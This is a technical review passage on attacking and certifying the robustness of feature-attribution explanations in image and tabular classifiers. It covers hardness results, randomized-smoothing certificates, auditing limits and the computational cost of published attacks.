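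In other models, finding a flip is far harder than finding a critical point. Suppose the gap is 0.3 everywhere except in one small region, where it dips below zero. Outside that region the gap is flat, so every point is a critical point and an attack that starts there stops before its first step. If the gap's gradient has a Lipschitz constant of 10, as in the earlier numerical example, a dip of radius 0.36 can reach below zero. If the attacker may change each of 16 features by up to 0.4, the allowed inputs form a box with 2¹⁶, or 65,536, corners. Neighbouring corners are 0.8 apart, so dips centred on different corners don't overlap. Each query can therefore rule out at most one corner, and in the worst case the attacker needs 65,536 queries, a number that doubles with each extra feature.

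Carmon and colleagues cite Nemirovski and Yudin's classical theorem that the number of queries needed to get near a function's lowest value grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They study critical points because minimising functions in general would take too many queries.

An exponential minimum hinders attackers, but it also applies to a lender who tests the model by attacking it, so the lender would probably miss the dip too. The bound doesn't apply to a developer who put the dip there and knows where it is.

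### Attackers who can read the weights

A white-box attacker has the model's formula and could in principle work out where the dips are without querying every corner. NP-hardness limits this kind of attacker, just as it limits defenders who try to compute Lipschitz constants. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network produce a specified output.

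An attack on a prediction is closely related to a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would have altered the decision. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey how hard such changes are to compute. Finding the smallest change is NP-hard for ensembles of models and for most single models. The main exceptions are decision trees, decision diagrams, and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature can only push the decision one way. They also prove that in several settings it is hard even to find a change within a fixed factor of the smallest. Almost all of the work they review assumes that each feature has only a few possible values, such as yes or no.

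Proving that a prediction is safe can be harder still. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results on two kinds of feature sets. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can alter the prediction if they change, so it is in effect an attack. A sufficient reason is a set that guarantees the prediction as long as its features stay fixed, whatever happens to the rest, so it is a kind of certificate.

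| Model | Smallest contrastive reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂-hard |

The class Σ₂ is one level above NP and probably harder. An attacker can demonstrate a contrastive reason with one altered input, but for a sufficient reason the defender has to find a set of features and then show that no change to the others affects the prediction. Similarly, Marro and Lombardi proved in 2023 that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, while training one to be robust is Σ₂-hard, even for a single example.

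These results concern the predicted class, not the order of saliency scores. A short argument extends the hardness to rankings. Take a group of people, some of whom are friends, and ask whether we can split them into two teams so that at least K friendships run between the teams. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Give each person i an input zᵢ, add two more inputs u and v, and let the attacker set every input anywhere between −1 and 1. Let the model's score be

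u + max(0, D + 2v − 2K − 1),

where D is the sum of |zᵢ − zⱼ| over all pairs of friends. A small ReLU network can compute this score.

At the origin, the second term is zero. The saliency score of u is 1 and that of every other input is 0, so a top-1 explanation consists of u. The ranking changes only if the second term becomes positive, which raises the score of v to 2, above that of u. The attacker maximizes D by setting every zᵢ to −1 or 1. This splits the people into two teams and makes D twice the number of friendships between them. With v = 1, the second term can become positive exactly when some split has at least K friendships between the teams. An algorithm that could always tell whether a ranking can flip within the budget would therefore solve the maximum-cut problem. Adding a constant to the score keeps the predicted class the same throughout.

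Deciding whether a flip exists is NP-hard for ReLU networks when the budget limits the change to each feature. Finding just a critical point, where no small allowed move helps to first order, can also be hard. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) covers quadratic functions inside a box, which is the form the gap takes when the score is cubic. Finding a critical point of these functions is complete for the class CLS, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. Finding a local minimum is NP-hard.

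### Why most attacks are easy anyway

NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases of a problem, and this attack is hard only when the model can barely be flipped. Suppose there are 100 friendships in the example and the best split puts 80 of them between the teams. If K is 80, the model can barely be flipped, and the attacker has to find a best split. Many splits will do if K is 56. A random split puts 50 friendships between the teams on average, and the attacker can improve on it by moving one person at a time.

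Trained image models seem to be far from that point. Random noise displaced most of the top pixels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, and almost every attack by Chen and colleagues on image and graph models flipped a pair at its first step. Many of the hardness proofs concern finding the smallest possible perturbation, which an attacker who needs any flip within the budget doesn't have to do. Artelt and colleagues note that the popular methods for finding counterfactuals are heuristics that usually find a change that works but can't guarantee it is the smallest.

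The difficulty also depends on the type of model. In the maximum-cut example, the effect of one person's input depends on their friends' inputs. A generalised additive model has no such interactions, because its score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that finding the smallest set of features that can change such a model's prediction takes only polynomial time if the functions are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces. If the functions are neural networks or boosted trees, the problem is NP-complete for continuous inputs but easy when each feature can take only a few listed values, as with many entries on a loan application.

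Saliency rankings are also easy to attack in a spline model. Each feature's score is the slope of its own curve, which depends only on that feature's value. An attacker who can change each feature by a limited amount can find the lowest slope income can reach and the highest slope spouse can reach, then set both at once. If the first is below the second, the ranking of the two features flips. Otherwise, no perturbation within the limits can flip it, and the same short calculation gives the lender a certificate with no more work than the attacker does. The certificate stays valid if the attacker must also preserve the prediction.

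Some hardness proofs also depend on numbers with many digits. Bassan and colleagues study the problem of computing exact Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution that averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the others. For an additive classifier whose features take a few listed values, this is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. But the problem is no longer hard if the model's weights have few digits. A lender could round the weights and compute the values exactly, provided the rounded model makes the same decisions.

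For a general network, the worst cases are a bigger problem for the defender than for the attacker. A perturbation that causes a flip is a short proof that one exists, and anyone can check it by running the model, but there may be no short proof that no flip exists. In the friendship example with K = 81, the lender would have to show that every possible split falls short, while an attacker who fails can move on to another applicant or model.

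### When the auditor does the work

Lower bounds can even help the person who gives misleading explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who receives a model's decisions for a set of people and an explanation for each person. Each explanation is a simple local classifier that is supposed to agree with the model in a region around that person. The auditor wants to estimate how often the explanations and the model disagree.

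To test an explanation, the auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the same region. If the regions are too small, the sample will contain hardly any such people, and the auditor can't tell an honest set of explanations from a false one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a lower bound on the data an auditor needs and an upper bound showing that auditing works when the regions are reasonably large. They find that in practice the regions are often so small that auditing is infeasible, especially when there are many features.

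The number of applicants an auditor must sample rises quickly with the number of features. If applicants are spread evenly over 16 features, and each explanation holds over a tenth of the range of each feature, a region contains one applicant in 10¹⁶, and 10¹⁶ is far more than the number of people alive. An auditor would need a sample of over 100 million just to find any two applicants who share a region. Real applicants cluster together, so the true numbers would be lower, but they would still rise quickly.

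This obstacle arises because the auditor can't submit invented applications close to a real one, which would provide plenty of nearby decisions. A lender could therefore give false reasons with little risk that an audit of decisions and explanations would expose them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* points out that even an explanation that passes such an audit, because it agrees with the model throughout its region, can still mislead in some other way.

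An auditor could instead ask for global explanations, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, finding a global sufficient or contrastive reason from which no feature can be dropped takes polynomial time, even for a neural network. They use a probabilistic definition, which requires the reason to hold for a chosen share of cases. The same task for a single prediction is NP-hard. But a global explanation describes an average over many applicants, so the auditor can't use it to check whether the reasons given to one of them were true.

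## Certificates that cover every attack within a radius

A certificate guarantees that no attack within a given radius will succeed, however many iterations the attacker runs and whether or not they have the model's weights.

The safe radius is one such certificate, but it is usually too small to be useful for deep networks and is unavailable for ReLU networks. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by replacing the explanation with an average, or a vote, over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly as the input changes, even if the underlying model has many abrupt jumps.

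### How noise produces a guarantee

Researchers first used smoothing to protect predictions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. Applying the method to a ranking takes four steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and compute the explanation for the noisy copy.
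2. Check a yes-or-no property of that explanation, such as whether income ranks above savings.
3. Repeat this many times and record the share p of copies for which the answer is yes.
4. Work out how far p could fall if the input moved by a distance r.

Moving the input by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The share p falls furthest when a flat boundary separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs and the cloud moves straight towards the "no" side. No other arrangement with the same p can lose more, whatever the model looks like. Only one dimension matters in this worst case, and the new share is

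Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The answer stays "yes" for a majority of copies as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the two-feature model with σ = 0.15, income ranks first in 97% of noisy copies. The radius is then 0.15 × 1.886, or 0.283, which is exactly the distance to the nearest flip. The match is exact because the boundary between the two rankings is flat, which is the worst case the formula assumes. Any other σ gives the same radius. In the ReLU example, where x₂ overtakes x₁ at a crease 0.01 away, the original ranking holds in 52.7% of copies, and the formula again gives the correct radius of 0.01.

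Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the defender estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 97 of 100 copies rank income first, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 87.6%, which certifies a radius of 0.17. With 10,000 copies and the same 97% share, the radius rises to about 0.27. In the crease example, it takes several thousand copies to tell 52.7% from an even split. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the defender's own sample, provided the defender draws the noise after the input arrives. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an input on which that particular sample is misleading.

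The guarantee covers the vote, which can differ from the model's original explanation. In the cubic model, income ranks first for the applicant but falls behind savings once x₁ moves by more than 0.2. With σ = 0.4, savings ranks first in 62% of noisy copies. Savings is therefore the top feature in the smoothed explanation, with a certified radius of 0.12, although income is the top feature in the applicant's original saliency map.

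### Certifying a top-k list

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the guarantee from one pair to a whole top-k list. They started from SmoothGrad, an existing method that averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the smoothing bound applies to averages as well as to votes. When the input moves by ρ, Φ⁻¹ of a feature's average score changes by at most ρ/σ. One feature may fall by that amount while another rises by it, so the first is sure to stay ahead if

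Φ⁻¹(first score) − Φ⁻¹(second score) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

To cover a list, they compare scores that are some way apart in the ranking. With k = 10, suppose the eighth score is far enough above the twelfth to meet this condition. If a feature ranked twelfth or lower entered the top ten, the first eight would all still rank above it, so they would stay in the top ten. Otherwise, only the eleventh could enter, and at most one feature would drop out. Either way, at least eight of the ten remain, so P@k can't fall below 80%.

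Sampling error severely weakens this certificate for SmoothGrad itself. SmoothGrad's inventors suggested averaging over 50 noisy copies. For a colour image with 150,528 values, Levine and colleagues calculate that each average could be off by up to 0.395 at 95% confidence, so two scores would have to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies reduces the error to 0.031, but the certificates were still nearly useless.

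Simplifying each noisy map before averaging produced useful certificates. The highest scores, for instance the top tenth, become 1 and the rest become 0. A variant that kept intermediate scores but capped the highest 1% worked almost as well. Without the cap, that variant certified almost nothing, probably because a few extreme scores squeezed all the others towards zero, leaving gaps too narrow to certify.

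Suppose the simplified map for each noisy copy marks its top 500 pixels. If a pixel's share is the fraction of copies that mark it, the shares add up to 500, so fewer than 1,000 pixels can have a share above one half. A pixel marked in at least half of the copies is therefore in the top 1,000 of the smoothed map. With enough copies, it stays there under a perturbation much smaller than the noise.

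A weak certificate doesn't prove that an explanation is fragile. Levine and colleagues also tried a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. Its largest certificate guaranteed an overlap of only 0.02%, but in attacks on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this version held up about as well as their certified method.

The certificate is also useful to someone who has only the altered input. If a doctor receives a scan that was altered by at most ρ, the original lies within ρ of the received scan. A certificate computed for the received scan therefore guarantees that its smoothed explanation overlaps with the original's, even though the doctor has never seen the original.

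Levine and colleagues contrast their method with one by Lee and others, which computes the distance from an input to a ReLU network's nearest crease. That certificate isn't subject to sampling error and covers the original explanation, but its radius can't extend past the crease.

### Certifying each pixel

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, certifies each pixel separately, whereas a guarantee that 80% of the top pixels will stay doesn't identify which ones. The method treats the explanation as a segmentation, in which every pixel of an image gets a label. Pixels with scores in the top half, or some smaller top share, are labelled "important" and the rest "unimportant". The method labels every pixel in each noisy copy of the image. If one label's true share across the noisy copies exceeds a threshold τ for a pixel, the pixel receives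 that label with a certificate. Otherwise, the method abstains.

Their standard settings are σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75, 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence. Suppose that a pixel is in the top half in 97 of the 100 copies. If its true share were only 75%, a count of 89 or more would occur less than 0.1% of the time, so 97 votes are enough to certify a single pixel. For the 0.1% to cover all 50,176 pixels of an image at once, a simple correction raises the requirement to 96 votes, and the pixel still passes. The certified radius is

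R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10.

The formula uses the threshold of 75% instead of the pixel's own 97%, so every certified pixel has the same radius. Raising the threshold enlarges the radius but requires more samples. With a threshold of τ = 0.95, Anani and colleagues could certify nothing for any method. This is because if a pixel's true share were 95%, all 100 copies would still agree 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote can't rule out a true share of 95% at an error rate of 0.1%. Certifying a single pixel would take at least 135 copies.

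According to the theorem they use, which Fischer and others stated for segmentation, a certified pixel keeps its label everywhere within the radius. The smoothing bound supports a slightly weaker claim. A pixel that is important in 80% of noisy copies might be important in only 57% after a move of 0.10. That is still a majority, but it is below the threshold, so the method would abstain. An attacker may therefore be able to blank out parts of a certified map, but can't turn an important pixel into an unimportant one.

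A radius of 0.10 is small for an image. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 units, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Anani and colleagues don't give the scale of their pixel values, but if it runs from 0 to 1, an attacker within 0.10 could change at most 650 of the image's 150,528 colour values by one unit out of 255. Anani and colleagues also certified radii of 0.17 and 0.22 by adding more noise, but most methods then abstained on more pixels.

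### Twelve methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. Four were convolutional and one was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They certified only ten of the methods on the transformer. They used only 100 images because sampling took so much computation, and two of the networks had classified all 100 with high confidence.

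With plain saliency maps, almost none of the input pixels were certified. Integrated gradients did no better. This agrees with the early experiment in which random noise displaced most of the top pixels, since a pixel that moves in and out of the top half under noise can't get 75% of the votes. Smoothing can in principle certify any explanation method, but the certified maps for these two were mostly blank.

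Two other methods, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), did much better. RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by how confident the model remains when that pixel is visible. LRP passes the model's score backwards through the network by fixed rules. RISE had the highest share of certified pixels at the input, with LRP second. RISE is probably stable partly because it already averages over 6,000 random masks for each explanation. Certifying one image with 100 noisy copies therefore takes 600,000 runs of the model.

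All the methods received more certificates when Anani and colleagues computed scores at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged the result to image size. On the transformer, that layer is a 14 by 14 grid, so the map is more stable partly because it contains less detail. A user can recover some detail by overlaying certified maps for several cut-offs. In a picture of a fish, LRP marked the whole fish at a cut-off of 50% and its eye at 5%. But the certificates don't cover the order of pixels between two cut-offs.

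### Guarantees for most perturbations

Gaussian noise suits pixels better than features that are either present or absent, which Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) study in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They keep the features an explanation has selected, hide the rest, and check whether the model's prediction changes when they restore some of the hidden ones. In one of their pictures, the patches that the explanation method LIME selects are enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but restoring three more patches changes the prediction to coral reef.

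An explanation is hard stable at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. It is soft stable at a given rate if that share of the possible additions leaves the prediction alone. The defender estimates the rate by trying random additions, and needs at least

ln(2/β)/(2a²)

of them to be within a of the true rate, except with probability β. For an error of one percentage point and 99% confidence, that is 26,492 additions, regardless of the number of features.

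If every addition in the sample preserves the prediction, a smaller sample is enough. After 459 successes in a row, the defender can be 99% confident that at most 1% of additions would change the prediction. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify hard stability, but an attacker can choose the additions. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49. There are 529,544 ways to restore up to three of the other 147, so if 1% of them changed the prediction, an attacker would have about 5,300 to find and would need only one.

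An earlier method by Xue and others proves hard stability using a smoothed classifier, which averages predictions over inputs with features removed at random. If the classifier keeps each feature with probability λ, the certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) added features. Keeping a quarter of the features therefore limits the radius to two and makes the classifier less accurate. Jin and colleagues can use the original model and certify additions of 100 patches because their guarantee is weaker than hard stability. In their tests on images, LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave more stable selections than gradient-based methods.

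The certificate does not limit attacks on the explanation, because it concerns the prediction for one fixed selection of features, much like a sufficient reason that holds most of the time. If someone alters the image and LIME selects different patches, the new selection may be as stable as the old one.

### Finding the features an attacker changed

Some attackers try to change the prediction without changing the explanation, so that nobody notices the tampering. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) give what they describe as the first provable defence against this. It guarantees that some of the features the attacker changed will appear among the most important features in the explanation.

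The method works only for ensembles that classify an input by taking many random subsets of its features, predicting a class from each subset, and taking a vote. A feature's importance is proportional to how often the subsets containing it produce a vote for the winning class. The ensemble has already made these predictions, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation.

Suppose a text has ten words and each vote in the ensemble is based on a different pair of them. There are 45 pairs, and each word appears in nine, so an attacker who changes one word can change at most nine votes. To flip the prediction, the attacker has to gain votes for the new class from the pairs that contain the changed word, which tends to raise that word's importance. From the original vote shares and importance scores, Wang and Jia compute how many of the changed words must rank among the most important whenever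 the prediction flips.

Tests of the certificate used three text datasets, with 10,000 subsets per text and 99% confidence. The share of changed words that the explanation was guaranteed to include was higher when the explanation listed more words, and lower when the attacker could change more of them. Separate tests, which did not use the certificate, ran actual attacks that planted trigger words in film reviews. The explanation's top five words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the underlying model.

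### Bounds that assume the map is nearly linear

A defender who wants to keep the explanation and the model can settle for an approximate bound. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) assumes that the attribution scores change linearly within the perturbation budget ρ. For a saliency map, the scores can then move a total distance of at most ρ times the largest factor by which the Hessian at the original input can stretch any vector. If the budget limits each feature separately, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even under this assumption, so the paper uses a looser bound that is easy to compute.

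The bound is exact in the two-feature model, where the assumption holds. The assumption fails in the cubic model, and the bound incorrectly gives zero as the largest possible change.

Wang and Kong checked their bounds against over 10 million attacks. When the attack budget was a straight-line distance, up to 6.2% of the attacked explanations moved further than the bound allowed, depending on the dataset and the training method. On CIFAR-10 the highest figure was 0.42%. These attacks used a standard method for changing predictions, so attacks aimed at the explanation might have broken the bound more often. When the budget instead limited the change to each feature, they attacked the explanations directly, and the looser bound held every time.

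One correction to the straight-line bound measures the true change at the perturbation that the linear approximation predicts is worst, then scales the bound up if that change is larger than predicted. No attack exceeded the scaled bound, but the correction checks the curvature in only one direction, so the result is a well-tested estimate, not a proof. The Hessian also becomes very large, with about 9 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 23 billion for an ImageNet photograph.

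### A smoothed bound with a faulty proof

A year later the same researchers described the assumption of linearity as strict and the computation as heavy. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) instead smooth the scores by averaging them over noise drawn evenly from a ball around the input. When the input moves, the ball moves with it, and only the parts of the two balls that don't overlap can change the average. They derive a minimum for the cosine similarity between the old and new maps from the volume of those parts and an upper limit on the scores. Cosine similarity is 1 for maps that point in the same direction, 0 for maps at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

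The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is a model with one input and the score |x|, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. With noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the smoothed slope is 0.1 at x = 0.1 and −0.1 at x = −0.1. The cosine similarity between these two explanations is −1, but the formula guarantees at least 0.45.

The formula wrongly treats a change at right angles to the original map as the worst case, because a change that points partly backwards can turn the map further. The 2023 paper gives the correct formula for this step. Under it, there is no guarantee wherever the published minimum is below 0.71, which includes every minimum the 2024 paper reports. The ImageNet minimums range from 0.17 to 0.30, which would be weak guarantees even if they were valid.

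For large images, the corrected bound covers only very small perturbations, because two balls in many dimensions hardly overlap unless their centres are very close. With 150,528 inputs and a noise radius of 3.5, the largest in the paper, it can't cover a perturbation longer than about 0.012. In the paper's tests on MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images in each setting fell below the published minimum. The published formula may therefore describe ordinary attacks quite well, but a defender can't rely on it against every attack.

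The table sets the guarantees side by side.

| Work | What it guarantees | Perturbations covered | Confidence | Samples per input | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | How many top-k features stay | All within ρ | 95% | 8,192 | Smoothed map |
| Anani and colleagues | Each certified pixel's majority label | All within R | 99.9% | 100 | Smoothed map |
| Jin and colleagues | Share of additions that keep the prediction | Random additions of features | Chosen by the user | 26,492 for one point of error at 99% | Any selection, original model |
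| Wang and Jia | How many changed features appear in the list | Changes to a few features that flip the prediction | 99% | 10,000 | Ensemble's own explanation |
| Wang and Kong, 2023 | Largest change in the scores | All within ρ, if the map is linear there | Approximate | None, but needs the Hessian | Original map of a softplus network |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | Smallest cosine similarity | All within ρ, but the proof fails | None | 100,000 | Smoothed map |

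### Sampling noise in SHAP and LIME

Some work on "stable" rankings deals with random variation between runs rather than attacks. SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from a random selection of feature combinations, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on random variations of the input. Two runs on the same model and loan application can therefore rank the features differently. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) address this in *Provably Stable Feature Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, which Jin and colleagues count among the certificates for explanations.

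A guarantee against sampling noise covers repeated runs on the same input, but a certificate against attacks has to hold when the input changes. In the two-feature model, the saliency scores are exact and every run gives the same ranking, yet a move of 0.283 brings the applicant to the point where the ranking flips. Extra samples can't prevent that, because they only make the ranking for the altered input more certain.

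Smoothing certificates involve both kinds of guarantee. The confidence level accounts for the randomness in the defender's samples, while the certificate holds for every attack within the radius. Drawing more samples raises the confidence level and can enlarge the radius up to a limit set by the true share of votes.

### Faithfulness, larger changes and changed models

An explanation that ignores the input is perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues found something close to this when they used plain gradients at the last layer of the convolutional networks. The gradient maps had the highest certification rates of any method at that layer, but they were nearly constant grid patterns. To test whether certified maps highlighted the right things, the researchers put four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and counted how many of the certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter.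 The gradient maps scored about as well as chance.

A second test was misleading for the same maps. Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. It fell steeply for the grid patterns, which would normally suggest that the maps marked the pixels the model relied on. They attribute the fall to the holes the deletion left in the image. RISE and LRP did well on both tests, so a certified map can be informative, but the certificate is not evidence that it is.

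Certificates also don't cover attacks beyond their radius. Shifting every pixel by 8 units, as the early control experiment did, would move a colour image 224 pixels square a straight-line distance of about 12, or 120 times the radius of 0.10. Certifying that distance with a threshold of 75% would require noise with a standard deviation of 18 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would leave nothing of the image. Adversarial training has no such fixed limit, but it doesn't provide a proof.

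Finally, each certificate applies to only one set of weights. If the lender retrains the model, someone has to collect new votes. A lender could also train a model so that its explanations never mention race, then certify them. The certificate would be valid, and it would show that no applicant could bring race into the explanation by changing the data slightly.

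## What attacks on explanations cost in practice

A thousand attack steps against the saliency map of a large image network take about 12 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost about a cent. Both figures are estimates based on the number of passes through the network and an assumed speed and rental price for the GPU.

### The cost of one step

The work an attack takes can be measured in predictions, where one prediction is a single forward pass through the network. A backward pass from the score to the input takes about as much work again. A step against a prediction needs only these two passes, so Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, put an attack of 20 to 100 steps at roughly 40 to 200 predictions. A step against a saliency map takes about four predictions, because the attacker also has to differentiate the map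 by working back through both passes, which adds about two.

VGG-16, the network Dombrowski and colleagues used in most of their experiments, needs about 31 billion arithmetic operations to classify a photograph, so an attack step against its saliency map needs about 124 billion. Current data-centre GPUs can perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, but processing a single image uses only a small part of the chip. At an assumed 10 trillion operations per second, a step takes 12.4 milliseconds. The table also assumes a price of $3 per GPU-hour.

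| Target | Time per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, small images in large batches | 0.15 ms | 0.02 s, under 0.01 cents | 0.15 s, 0.01 cents | 2.5 minutes, 13 cents |
| Saliency map, one photograph | 12.4 ms | 1.2 s, 0.1 cents | 12 s, 1 cent | 3.4 hours, $10 |
| Integrated gradients with 30 gradients, one photograph | 372 ms | 37 s, 3 cents | 6 minutes, 31 cents | 4.3 days, $310 |

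The figure for small images comes from a measurement by Hahnemann and colleagues, who attacked 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with 200 steps each in about 600 seconds on two consumer GPUs. That is 8 million steps in 1,200 GPU-seconds, including training the model. These steps took unusually little GPU time because GradCAM needs gradients only for the network's later layers and they processed the images in batches of 1,000. An attacker with only one image can also fill a batch by starting from many random points at once.

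The 2.5 million steps in the earlier upper-bound example would take less than nine hours and cost $26 at the rate for a photograph.

### What published attacks used

The next table gives the settings of several published attacks. The times assume that differentiating a gradient takes as long on every network as it does on VGG-16. SqueezeNet, AlexNet and ResNet20 are much smaller, so their real times would be shorter.

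| Attack | Explanation and network | Steps | Gradients per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Saliency map, SqueezeNet | 300 | 1 | 4 s |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Integrated gradients, SqueezeNet | 300 | 100 | 6 minutes |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Saliency map, VGG-16 | 1,500 | 1 | 19 s |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 500 | 30 | 3 minutes |
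| Dombrowski and colleagues | Saliency map, AlexNet | 4,000 | 1 | 50 s |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies, VGG-16 | 1,500 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| Hahnemann and colleagues | GradCAM, ResNet20 | 500 | 1 | 6 s |

None of these attacks would cost more than about 31 cents per image. The attack on SmoothGrad used as many steps as the one on the plain saliency map but ended much further from its target explanation. Each step cost ten times as much, but this added only 14 cents in total, which can't explain the difference. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate because its smoother map gave the attack less to exploit.

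Finding good settings takes far more work than running the attack. For each kind of attack, Hahnemann and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of step size and loss weighting on 2,000 images, with 200 steps per image. That is 400 million steps, which takes about 17 GPU-hours and costs about $50 at the measured rate. An attacker does this once and can reuse the settings on every image.

The choice of objective also greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. One of their attacks tries to change the prediction and make GradCAM highlight a square in the corner of the image. When it pushed the prediction away from the true class, it fooled only 23% of the explanations, because the model's growing confidence in the wrong class made the prediction term large enough to outweigh the explanation term. When it instead aimed for the most likely wrong class, it fooled 99%. A bound on the number of steps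 doesn't capture this difference, because it assumes a given objective.

### A hundred steps or a thousand

The prices above support Carlini and colleagues' point that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, because the difference for one photograph is about a cent. They discuss attacks on predictions, but their argument extends to explanations because it depends only on the cost of a step, and doubling that cost changes little. They also cite a white-box attack that needed a million iterations. On a network like VGG-16, that many would cost about $5 against a prediction and $10 against a saliency map, which anyone with a serious reason to attack could afford.

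They therefore advise researchers to run an attack until it stops improving, and to check this by doubling the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too low. An attack tends to need more iterations when the perturbation budget is larger and fewer when the step size is larger.

Attacks on explanations seem to need more iterations than attacks on predictions. Hahnemann and colleagues ran the attack with the square for 5 to 500 steps. The damage to the model's predictions levelled off early, but the explanation kept moving towards its target until at least 200 steps. The step size is probably part of the reason. Their tuned attack moved each pixel by 0.001 per step, so it needed 31 steps to reach the edge of the budget, while their attack on predictions alone could get there in four. A researcher who copies the number of steps from work on predictions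 may well stop the attack too soon.

The doubling test requires a perturbation budget that doesn't depend on the number of steps. In the attack by Chen and colleagues on tabular data, only the cap on iterations limited how far the attack could move. Doubling the iterations would also double that maximum distance, so a higher success rate wouldn't show that the original search had been too short.

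An attack can also pass the test because it is stuck. In the earlier three-feature example, an attack on the sum of the gaps never moves, so it fails after both 100 and 200 steps. Yet about one in seven random perturbations flips the ranking if each feature may change by up to 0.4. Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that would catch this, including gradient-free attacks and a search through many thousands of random perturbations.

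### Attacks with a single step

Some attacks on explanations need very few steps. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. They approximated the influence of the top three examples as a linear function of the input. One step is enough to find the best perturbation for a linear function when the change to each pixel is limited.

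*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) attacks feature attributions in one step without access to the model's weights. Suppose the model classifies a photograph as a dog, with cat as the runner-up. The attacker does the following:

1. Look through a collection of cat pictures for the one that the model classifies as a cat with the most confidence.
2. Request an explanation for that picture and keep the share k of its pixel values with the highest positive scores.
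3. Blend those values into the dog photograph at the same positions, with a weight α of between 3% and 15%.

Pesce and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with two networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change in an explanation by adding up the absolute changes in its scores and dividing by the total of the original scores. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise of matching strength. The table gives their results for saliency maps with k = 10%, with changes in confidence in percentage points.

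| Network | Strength α | Change in map, attack | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, attack | Change in confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 61% | 52% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 73% | 65% | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 50% | 24% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.09 | 93% | 52% | 2.9 | 0.8 |

At equal strength, the attack beats noise clearly on ViT-B16 and narrowly on ResNet-18. With another explanation method, DeepLIFT SHAP, noise did slightly better on ResNet-18 when k was 5% or less. Noise also looks better when it is stronger than the attack. On ResNet-18, noise at 0.12 changed the map more than the attack at 0.06 and disturbed the model's confidence less. The same was true on ViT-B16 for noise at 0.09 and the attack at 0.03, although the changes in confidence were almost equal. The attack's main advantage is probably that a weaker perturbation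 is harder to see.

The percentages also don't measure how many top features the attack displaced. If every score in a map doubled, the change would be 100%, but the ranking would be the same.

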